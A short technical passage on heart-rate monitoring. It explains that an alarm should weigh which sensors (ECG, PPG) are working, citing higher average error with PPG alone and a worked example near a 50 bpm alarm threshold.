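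Finally, the planner or alarm should account for which sensors the answer depends on and how accurate the model is with those sensors. The heart-rate gate with the quality index had an average error of 1.99 beats per minute over all test windows, but 4.36 when only the PPG was working. Suppose an alarm sounds below 50 beats per minute and the monitor reads 53. That reading is probably safe if both sensors are working, but if only the PPG is working, the true rate could easily be below 50, so the monitor should signal that the ECG electrodes need checking.
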